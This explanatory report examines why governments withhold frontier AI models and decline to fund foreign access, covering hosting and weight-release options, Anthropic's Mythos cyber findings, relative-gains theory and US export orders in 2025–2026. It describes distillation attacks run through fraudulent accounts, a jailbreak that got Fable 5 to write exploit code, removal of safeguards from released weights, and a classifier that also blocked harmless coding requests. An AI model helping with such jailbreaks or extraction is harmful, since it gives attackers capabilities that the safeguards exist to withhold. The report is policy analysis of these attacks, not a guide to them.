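# Why states are reluctant to share strategically important AI models and to pay for international AI access

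## What sharing a model or funding access involves

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A few companies make these models, nearly all in the United States and China. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report that the two countries account for about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI and all fifty of the top-ranked models. People, firms and governments elsewhere therefore rely largely on AI built abroad. Their access depends partly on whether the producing country's government allows a model to be shared abroad, and partly on whether somebody can pay for its use.

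Governments are often reluctant both to share AI models and to pay for access abroad, but for different reasons. A state may forbid the transfer of a model it regards as strategically important. A state may also decline to fund foreigners' use of AI because it has other demands on its budget, even if it has no objection to the transfer. Clare, Manning and Dennis, summarising a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, treat both as a single obstacle, writing that states "may be reluctant to divert resources or share strategically important AI models".

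A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the learned numbers that turn a request into an answer. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without its developer. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but copying their weights costs very little. Someone must also keep paying for compute, the computing power used to train and run models, for as long as the model is in use.

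The same report ranks ways of releasing a model in seven levels, from a model that nobody outside the company can use to one whose weights, data and code anyone may download without restriction. The levels matter to a government deciding what another country may have mostly because they affect how much the provider can still monitor use and withdraw access after release.

### Hosted access

Most users of a frontier model have hosted access, which means they send requests over the internet to computers that the provider controls and never receive the model's weights. They use either an application such as ChatGPT or a programming interface (API) that lets other software send the requests. Customers can write and program with the model, build products on it and, with some providers, fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. Providers will also adapt a model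 for a whole country without handing over its weights. OpenAI, for example, has been piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum.

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its model can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, revoke a customer's access or discontinue the model. A government with authority over the developer can order it to use these powers. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that such an order can cut off foreign customers' access to a model without notice and usually without remedy under their contracts, as happened in June 2026, when Anthropic disabled two models worldwide after a US directive.

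A provider's control over access is less precise than the list suggests. The provider cannot reliably tell a user's nationality from an account, so it may be unable to cut off foreigners without cutting off everybody. Customers also keep any text and code they received before access was withdrawn.

### A model run in the recipient's country

A provider can also run its model in a data centre on the recipient's territory. OpenAI offers this through its OpenAI for Countries programme. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) reported at the launch that OpenAI would work with partner countries to build and operate data centres serving localised versions of ChatGPT, that the partners would help fund them, and that OpenAI would consult the US government on where its technology could go.

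The United Arab Emirates was the first partner. Its Stargate UAE project is a $30 billion, one-gigawatt cluster, with the first 200 megawatts due online in 2026, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. In return for American chips and other technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States. The location also carries a physical risk. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and officials have since been reconsidering the layout of the larger campus that includes Stargate UAE.

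A country can host the chips that run a model without controlling the model. OpenAI performs inference (the computation that produces an answer) on chips inside the UAE for eligible organisations there, according to the late November 2026 version of *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, its help page for business and education customers. Logins, request routing and usage analytics may still take place elsewhere. OpenAI also decides which models run there. At the end of August it offered only GPT-5.2 for in-country use; by late November it offered the GPT-5.6 family, without several features available to customers in other regions.

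The security terms for OpenAI for Countries are stricter still. OpenAI must directly approve every person or organisation with access to its models, and it evaluates the risks of each new model before deploying it because some may be incompatible with certain locations. The recipient country gets a data centre on its soil and firmer control over its data, but OpenAI can still change or withdraw the model.

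Other arrangements shift more of the control. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, surveyed the in-country cloud services that large American companies sell to governments, and found three kinds:

- The American company runs the service but adds technical controls. Microsoft, for example, lets customers hold their encryption keys outside its cloud, so that they can make their data unreadable to Microsoft.
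- A local company runs the service on the American company's technology. In France, S3NS, which the defence group Thales majority-owns, operates a cloud built on Google's.
- The service runs on the customer's own premises, disconnected from the provider's network, with security-cleared local staff in charge. Defence and intelligence agencies are the main users.

Because a disconnected system has no live link to its provider, it should keep working if the provider's government orders a suspension, but the provider can't see what users are doing in real time. Meinhardt and colleagues note doubts about how disconnected some of these systems are, and about whether European defence agencies remain exposed to an American "kill switch". Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their ordinary cloud services in Europe, which suggests that local hosting does not put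 those services beyond the reach of US law.

### A copy of the weights

Once a recipient holds a model's weights, the provider can no longer cut off access. A company can license a copy of the weights to a chosen customer or publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. The holder can run the model on its own machines, keep sensitive data at home and fine-tune the model for a language that the market neglects. It can also remove the safeguards, connect the model to other software and pass on the result. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* observes that the holder can do all this without the developer's cooperation or even knowledge.

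The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains why publishing a model is irreversible. Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who saved a copy can still run it or post it again. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people who have the old one switch to it.

Some weaker tools still work after release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes watermarks embedded in the weights and methods for inferring which base model a variant descends from. Both help investigators trace a copy, but a user can defeat both with some effort. Licence terms offer little more protection. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence expressly prohibited. For the most capable models, it suggests a compromise in which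 only credentialed researchers may download the weights. Fewer people would then hold the weights, but the developer still could not recall their copies.

A copy of a model also has limits for the recipient. Someone must supply the computers to run it, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country would spend tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars on infrastructure to run open-weight or licensed models for its government and critical services. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) notes that the recipient still depends on the developer's training data and design choices, which can leave political and cultural biases in the model. The copy is also of a single version, and the developer may not share the next one.

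### Three routes to wider access

A state could share more than access to finished models. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) examines benefit sharing, meaning deliberate efforts to spread the gains from AI across countries for development, self-determination or diplomacy. It distinguishes three ways to do this.

**Sharing resources** means sharing the inputs to AI development: compute, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. Several states could pool computers, much as European states pool equipment for particle physics at CERN, or a donor could subsidise purchases of chips or cloud computing. A cautious donor has reason to prefer cloud computing, because the provider can adjust or withdraw it at any time, whereas the recipient holds the chips once they are delivered. Each input is also of limited use without the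 others, so a country with plenty of compute but few engineers will make little progress.

To widen access to AI systems, governments or companies could fund research that makes models cheaper to run, subsidise particular users, or charge less in poorer countries, where price is a real barrier. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription came to at least a fifth of average annual income per person in low-income countries. Governments can also finance exports. Between January 2020 and September 2023 the Export-Import Bank of the United States, a government lender, authorised nearly $8 million to help foreign buyers purchase American AI technology.

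**Transferring proceeds.** Companies could pledge to give away profits above a high threshold, an idea known as the Windfall Clause. Governments could tax AI profits and put the revenue into development aid, which is government grants and cheap loans to poorer countries. Recipients can spend money on whatever they need most, even if it has nothing to do with AI. No model or chip crosses a border, so the transfer does not directly raise the security objections that sharing a model does.

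Access programmes, the publicly supported schemes that give people or institutions in other countries models, compute, data or training, use the first two routes.

### What companies own and what governments decide

Private companies own most frontier models, so a government's options are to allow or forbid a company to supply foreigners, buy access from it, or subsidise someone else's purchase.

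Governments can block foreign access to AI models through export control, a law requiring a government licence before a sensitive item goes to a foreign country or person. They have less power to provide access, because a licence allows a company to serve a foreign customer but does not oblige it to. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, OpenAI unilaterally shelved its Stargate project in the United Kingdom, a setback for British plans that no export licence could have prevented. Companies do have a commercial reason to sell widely, since a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad. But permission alone may bring very little to a country too poor to be an attractive market, and some government or donor has to pay. Recipients occasionally contribute something other than money, as Iceland did when it supplied data for its partnership with OpenAI on preserving the Icelandic language.

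Swiss public institutions built their own model, Apertus. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released it in September 2025. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the project received more than 10 million hours of processor time on Alps, the centre's supercomputer, as well as money from the universities' governing board and contributions from partners, chiefly the telecommunications company Swisscom. The team trained the model on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in more than 1,000 languages, and published the weights, the training data and the code. It released an updated version, Apertus 1.5, on 24 July 2026 under a licence that permits commercial use. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without using a commercial provider.

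No company had to agree to any of this, and anyone abroad may download the weights for free. However, Apertus is a limited precedent for sharing frontier AI. Imanol Schlag, one of its leaders, said in the announcement by CSCS (2026) that the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The Swiss offer also does not cover the cost of foreigners' use. CSCS runs Apertus 1.5 on its own computers, but that service is for CSCS users and the Swiss academic community.

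### Refusing permission and refusing to pay

A government can refuse permission to share a model without a vote of public money. Officials withhold a licence, and the company loses the sales. They do need legal authority and grounds for using it, normally national security. A government needs no such grounds to refuse to pay for access. It can leave the item out of the budget, even if the item is as harmless as a translation tool for rural clinics.

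Better monitoring or stricter safeguards might persuade an export control official to allow a sale, but they give a finance ministry no reason to fund one. Choosing what to share can also force a government to trade control against cost. Hosted access lets it withdraw the model later, but it must keep paying for as long as people use the model. Publishing the weights avoids those continuing costs but makes withdrawal impossible.

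A state can agree to share a model but refuse to fund access to it, or the reverse. The US government could allow an American company to sell its best model in Ethiopia and pay none of the cost. Dennis and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that a month's moderate use of one leading model through its API cost about $18, or 17 per cent of Ethiopia's monthly GDP per person, though prices were falling quickly. The US government could also pay for internet cables and training courses in Ethiopia while forbidding companies to send a frontier model's weights there.

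## The security case for withholding the strongest models

Governments that forbid the export of an AI model normally cite national security. The most detailed example of that reasoning comes from a company, the American developer Anthropic, which announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Instead, Anthropic gave the model to a limited group of organisations through its Project Glasswing programme. It presented this as its own decision, though it was also discussing the model's offensive and defensive uses with US officials. Its reasons apply equally to a government deciding whether to allow a model's export.

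### The same skill finds and exploits flaws

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that turned out to be exceptionally good at computer security. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), within a few weeks it found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run many firewalls. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. Developers fixed both before Anthropic described them.

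Knowledge of a software flaw helps defenders repair it but also helps attackers break in. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked the model to turn flaws already found in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Neither expertise nor cost was much of a barrier. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning, and a thousand searches of OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total.

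Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to do any of this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and say that the same improvements make the model better at both patching and attacking software. If they are right, a developer cannot easily sell foreign customers the model's programming ability without also giving them its hacking ability.

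A developer can, however, add safeguards that block dangerous requests. Anthropic said in May 2026 that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a model of this class. By the autumn developers were more confident. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would release its Astra model broadly, even though it had reached what OpenAI calls a "critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI would at first reserve Astra's most powerful cyber abilities for trusted testers. By then Anthropic had also publicly released a top model, Fable, with stronger cyber safeguards. Cyber capability is still a reason for caution, but it is now a clearer reason to restrict particular uses of a model than to withhold the whole model.

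### Nobody can recall released weights

Nobody can recall published weights, so a mistaken release does more lasting damage than a mistaken delay. A government that blocks a release can still allow it a month later.

The security case for withholding is stronger because developers don't always know what a model can do before they release it. A month before the Mythos Preview announcement, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That was true of Opus 4.6, but it didn't predict what its successor could do. Mythos Preview also scored so highly on most of Anthropic's existing security benchmarks that they no longer measured its limits, so the researchers had to test it on real software instead. A government official would therefore have reason to doubt that the test results for the next model showed everything it could do.

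The argument applies only to sharing copies of the weights, because a provider can suspend hosted access. The main security argument against hosted access is that customers can learn too much from the model's answers.

### Distillation turns access into capability

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it acquires some of the stronger model's abilities. The developer sends the stronger model many requests, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over developers that covertly distill a competitor's model.

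In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. An article in Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US House committee, and argues that China's apparent gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone.

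The numbers were much larger by September, when Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot.

Distillation is a security concern as well as a commercial one because the copy does not inherit the original model's safeguards. Anthropic reports that in its experiments, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges harvested from the original contained little about either subject, because the copy acquires a general ability to reason. If so, blocking dangerous questions would not be enough to keep dangerous abilities from spreading. And if the developer of the copy publishes its weights, no government can control where those abilities go.

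Anthropic's experience gives some support to withholding models as a way to prevent distillation. As of September, the company had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5, neither of which was open to the public. Safeguards also had some effect. Zhipu, another of the accused developers, tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which its staff thought were less well protected.

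Refusing to serve a rival country is not enough to stop distillation. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, yet most of the 5,380 fraudulent accounts in one Moonshot operation appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. A government that wanted to stop distillation would therefore have to ask for stricter checks on customers in friendly countries, which would affect people with no connection to the accused companies.

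#### The dispute over Kimi K3

The most prominent accusation concerns Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. K3 came close to the leading American models on several tests. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He published no technical evidence, according to the Hong Kong news outlet 星島頭條 in *Kimi K3｜白宮：月之暗面竊取美國AI模型 中方：停止詆毀抹黑* (2026).

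Moonshot had already denied the rumours. On 21 July, Huang Zhenxin, the head of its enterprise business, said that K3's improvement came from original work on the model's architecture, not from copying an existing model (林, 2026, *新模型爆火，月之暗面首次回應模型蒸馏、暂停新客订阅等质疑*). He pointed to three techniques Moonshot had developed, including a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training). The same article reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI thought distillation could not explain K3's performance, although he attacked the model for undermining the returns on frontier models.

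China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). Its spokesperson said that the Americans had no evidence and had ignored how soon the Chinese models appeared after the American ones. The spokesperson also called the complaint a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026), several independent researchers also said that evidence was lacking.

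Some evidence does suggest that K3's training data included Claude's answers. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of the answers he analysed, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, though a model can also pick up such phrases from text that people have posted online. Anthropic went further in its September report, saying that Moonshot had passed customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the answers for training. Moonshot declined to comment on that, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*.

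However, the September report mainly describes the use of Anthropic's Opus models, so it does not establish Kratsios's claim about Fable. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, and outsiders cannot inspect most of the account records it relies on. The evidence that Moonshot trained on Claude's answers is stronger than the evidence that K3 owes its performance to them. The second claim matters more to a government weighing restrictions on access, because restrictions will slow a rival only if its models depend on what it extracts.

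### A delay gives defenders time to patch

A flaw is useless to attackers once users have installed the fix. Project Glasswing aims to get as many fixes as possible installed before models like Mythos Preview become common. Its eleven outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

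This argument supports giving defenders a head start, not keeping models secret permanently. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to favour defenders in the long run. They compare the models with fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. People once worried that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defence. The researchers worry that attackers could gain the advantage during the transition if developers release models carelessly.

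In June 2026 the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence) gave a similar warning about AI-powered attacks on advanced systems. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they said in a joint statement quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, wrote that there was a "limited window" to strengthen defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

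The first results of what defenders did with the time came on 22 May, in an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version.

Progress was slower in open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers. Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, with these results:

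- The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.
- Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They found that 1,587 were real and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical.
- Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 high or critical flaws, including some that it passed on without review because maintainers had asked for them directly.
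- Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530, or about 14 per cent.

The last figure understates how useful the delay was. Many of the reports were recent, the industry normally allows 90 days before publishing a flaw, and Anthropic had probably missed some of the fixes. Still, Anthropic acknowledged that patching was a bottleneck. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. Users must then install the patch, which often takes much longer.

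A delay therefore helps most where a company can repair its own code quickly. It helps volunteers much less unless somebody also pays for checking and fixing. Other developers' progress also limits how long a delay is useful. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so the time available depends partly on how far open-weight models lag.

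### Whether withholding disarms friendly defenders

Restricting a model to keep it from attackers also keeps it from most of the people who protect systems against them. All eleven launch partners have their headquarters in the United States. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications, bringing the total to roughly 200. In the same announcement, it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools.

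One reply is that defenders can benefit from a model without using it. When the maintainers of OpenBSD fix a flaw that Mythos Preview found, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people in countries with no access to the model. Anthropic chose partners with this in mind, and estimated that an attack on the code of a typical new partner could affect more than 100 million people. But this helps only with widely used software. Nobody in the programme is likely to check code written specially for a tax authority or a regional electricity company.

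Defenders can also do a lot with models already on sale. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's Claude Security product, the company's business customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. But weaker models miss the most sophisticated flaws, which defenders without Mythos Preview would be least likely to find in any other way.

The best answer to the objection is to admit more defenders. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which now has three levels of access and lets qualifying security professionals apply to use its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic had said in February that security research programmes, along with educational accounts and start-ups, were among the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Providers that admit defenders quickly will therefore let in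 some impostors, though checking everybody thoroughly will delay genuine defenders.

The objection is strong against a blanket ban, such as the US order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 for everyone, but much weaker against selective access. Allies have complained about selective access because it still leaves foreign defenders dependent on an American company's choice of trusted partners and on the US government's consent.

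### A secret capability has intelligence value

Some capabilities are worth more to a state if others do not know about them. If only one intelligence agency knows of a weakness in a cipher, it may be able to read messages that the senders believe are secure, while its own government quietly moves to a safer cipher. The state could lose both advantages if it exported the model that found the weakness, because the recipient might use the model to find the same weakness.

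On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced discoveries that could have value of this kind. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, according to a joint statement published by OpenAI. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

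The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Anyone outside this group, including foreign governments, has to prepare for a weakness without knowing exactly what it is.

There is no public evidence that US agencies have used the weaknesses for espionage. The companies gave a defensive reason for their secrecy, saying that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. The US government has also urged a faster move to the post-quantum standards. Each system that moves leaves less for an eavesdropper to read, so this policy reduces any intelligence value the discoveries have. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*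 (2026) carries a New York Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA) asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. Such a request could reflect a wish to protect an intelligence advantage or a fear that the results would leak. The companies replied publicly that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Anthropic had been more open a few months earlier. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected any system in use. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green welcomed such public work. He argued that there could be no better time for it, because the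 world was already choosing new algorithms and would gain confidence in those that survived. His argument is most persuasive for algorithms that few people have adopted yet. Publishing an attack on one that banks and governments rely on would help attackers until those users had switched.

Secrets of this kind can also leak. The NSA developed EternalBlue, an attack on Microsoft Windows, and kept the underlying flaw secret for years. After the attack leaked in 2017, criminals and hostile states used it, most famously in the WannaCry outbreak that disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch by then, but many organisations had not installed it. A government that keeps a weakness secret for its intelligence value risks a rival finding or stealing it, and leaves its own citizens and allies exposed for as long as it keeps the secret.

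### Relative gains

The arguments so far all involve a specific harm, such as a cyberattack or a stolen capability. A state may also refuse a deal that harms nobody and benefits both sides, because its partner would benefit more. Scholars of international relations call this a concern with relative gains. Anthropic expressed a similar concern in its Glasswing announcement, which said that the United States and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

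Joseph Grieco, an American political scientist, expressed the idea as a formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988):

U = V − k(W − V)

Here U is the value a state places on a deal, V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state worries about falling behind. If k is zero, the state considers only its own gain. The higher k is, the more a gap in the partner's favour counts against the deal.

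Suppose that selling a model abroad brings the supplier a gain of 2, in revenue and influence, and the recipient a gain of 5, in higher productivity. Then U = 2 − k(5 − 2) = 2 − 3k, so the supplier accepts the deal if k is below 2/3 and refuses if k is above it. With k at 0.5, the deal is worth 0.5 to the supplier. With k at 1, it is worth −1, and the supplier refuses even though the sale would have made it better off in absolute terms.

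Better terms for the supplier raise the value of k at which it refuses. If the recipient also makes concessions that raise the supplier's gain to 3, and the recipient's own gain stays at 5, then U = 3 − 2k and the supplier refuses only once k exceeds 1.5. The UAE's concessions in return for American chips can be understood this way.

Grieco expected k to be lower when the partner is a long-standing ally than when it is an old adversary, and higher when the matter concerns security or when the partner can easily turn its gains into power in other areas. These factors make a frontier model hard to sell to a rival. The formula sets out the reasoning but cannot predict a decision, since nobody can measure V, W or k for a real AI deal.

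Duncan Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that the relative-gains argument is powerful when only two states are involved but weakens quickly as the number grows. A state that refuses every deal in which its partner gains more will fall behind the states that keep dealing with one another.

If the recipient in the same example can get a substitute from a third country, refusal leaves the supplier with nothing and the recipient with the value of the substitute. If that value is 1, refusal is worth −k to the supplier, which prefers refusal to the deal only when k exceeds 1, up from 2/3 without a substitute. If the substitute is worth 3 or more, the supplier does better to sell, however much it worries about falling behind. This calculation omits the third country's own gain from the sale, which would make refusal even less attractive.

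Snidal's reply is more persuasive when the United States or China deals with a third country that could buy from the other than when they deal with each other, because they are nearly the only two states competing in frontier AI.

Robert Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), questioned whether k, the weight a state gives to relative gains, belongs in its preferences. He modelled two states that care only about their own gains but may later go to war. When the expected losses from fighting are low enough to make war a realistic option, a state can later be harmed by its partner's larger gain, and cooperation breaks down. When those losses are too high for war to be worthwhile, the same two states can accept the same unequal deal. On this view, a government should ask what its partner could do to it with the extra gain.

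The answer to Powell's question depends on the model. A hostile government could do little harm to the supplier with a speech-recognition system for rural clinics, but it could do a good deal with a model as skilled at hacking as Mythos Preview, because states already break into one another's computers in peacetime with little risk of starting a war. Anthropic's September report describes a group that used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group's methods and targets are consistent with Russian state espionage, and it used models that Anthropic sold to the general public.

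## How the United States restricted access to its models in 2025 and 2026

American officials first issued an export rule for AI models on security grounds in January 2025, but abandoned it before any company had to comply. They next acted in June 2026, by sending one company an order in a private letter. The order lasted 18 days, but the government has kept an informal say over who gets the strongest American models.

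### The 2025 rule on model weights

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also included the first export controls on AI models, according to National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025). Companies would need a licence to send the weights of an advanced closed model (one with unpublished weights) to any other country. A model counted as advanced if training it took at least 10²⁶ computational operations. BIS would normally approve licences for 18 listed partners, among them Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and refuse them for other destinations, including Poland and India.

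The AI Diffusion Rule let American and allied companies move model weights to most countries without a licence, as BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explained. They had to store the weights in facilities that met security guidelines, according to the rule's text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). An American company could therefore have run its best model in its own data centre in India, but an Indian company could probably not have obtained a copy. The rule also covered weights that developers produced abroad on advanced chips made with American technology. It did not cover hosted access, so foreign customers could still have used the same models over the internet.

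Published weights needed no licence, because American export law does not cover technology that anyone can obtain. BIS extended this exemption to any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published one. The exemption also covered a private version of a published model that a company had trained further, unless the extra training exceeded a quarter of the original operations or 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, whichever was higher. If the published model had taken 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, for example, the company could have added up to 10²⁶ without needing a licence.

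The control would therefore have weakened each time somebody published a stronger model, so a Chinese release could have freed an American company from the licence requirement.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS promised a replacement and argued that the requirements would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. The rule was still legally in effect a year later, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Many lawyers had nonetheless written after the announcement as if the rule were gone.

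### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI, asking developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The period in an earlier plan was 90 days. According to Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' briefings, the order expressly states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two new models.

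Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report.

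At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company immediately needed a licence to send either model abroad or to give any foreign person access to it, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Within hours, Anthropic had disabled both models for all users worldwide, while its other models stayed available.

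#### Why Anthropic could not screen by nationality

Anthropic said that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a device is, and a payment card shows which bank issued it, but neither shows the user's citizenship. Blocking foreign internet addresses would still have left a Canadian engineer working in Seattle with access that the letter prohibited. When a business buys access for its staff, generally only the business knows who is using it. Checking passports would not have settled every case either, because American export law treats foreign citizens with permanent US residence as Americans.

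A company could build a system for checking identity documents if it had months, though it would lose some customers. Anthropic had one evening to comply with the order, and it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. The order therefore also cut off Americans, including the defenders for whom Anthropic had made Mythos 5 available. Tech Policy Press called export controls a "blunt tool" for the purpose.

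#### How the two models returned

The government eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 first. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick ended the model's licence requirement for organisations named in an annex and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, which had the stronger safeguards, remained restricted, presumably because the government could vet a few dozen or a few hundred organisations but not the general public.

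A further letter dated 30 June ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick said publicly that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and the less capable Opus 4.8 handled whatever was blocked. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

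Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 only for a set of American organisations. It said it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to its other partners, including those abroad. The company no longer needed a licence to supply them, so the government's influence over who received access did not depend on the June order remaining in force.

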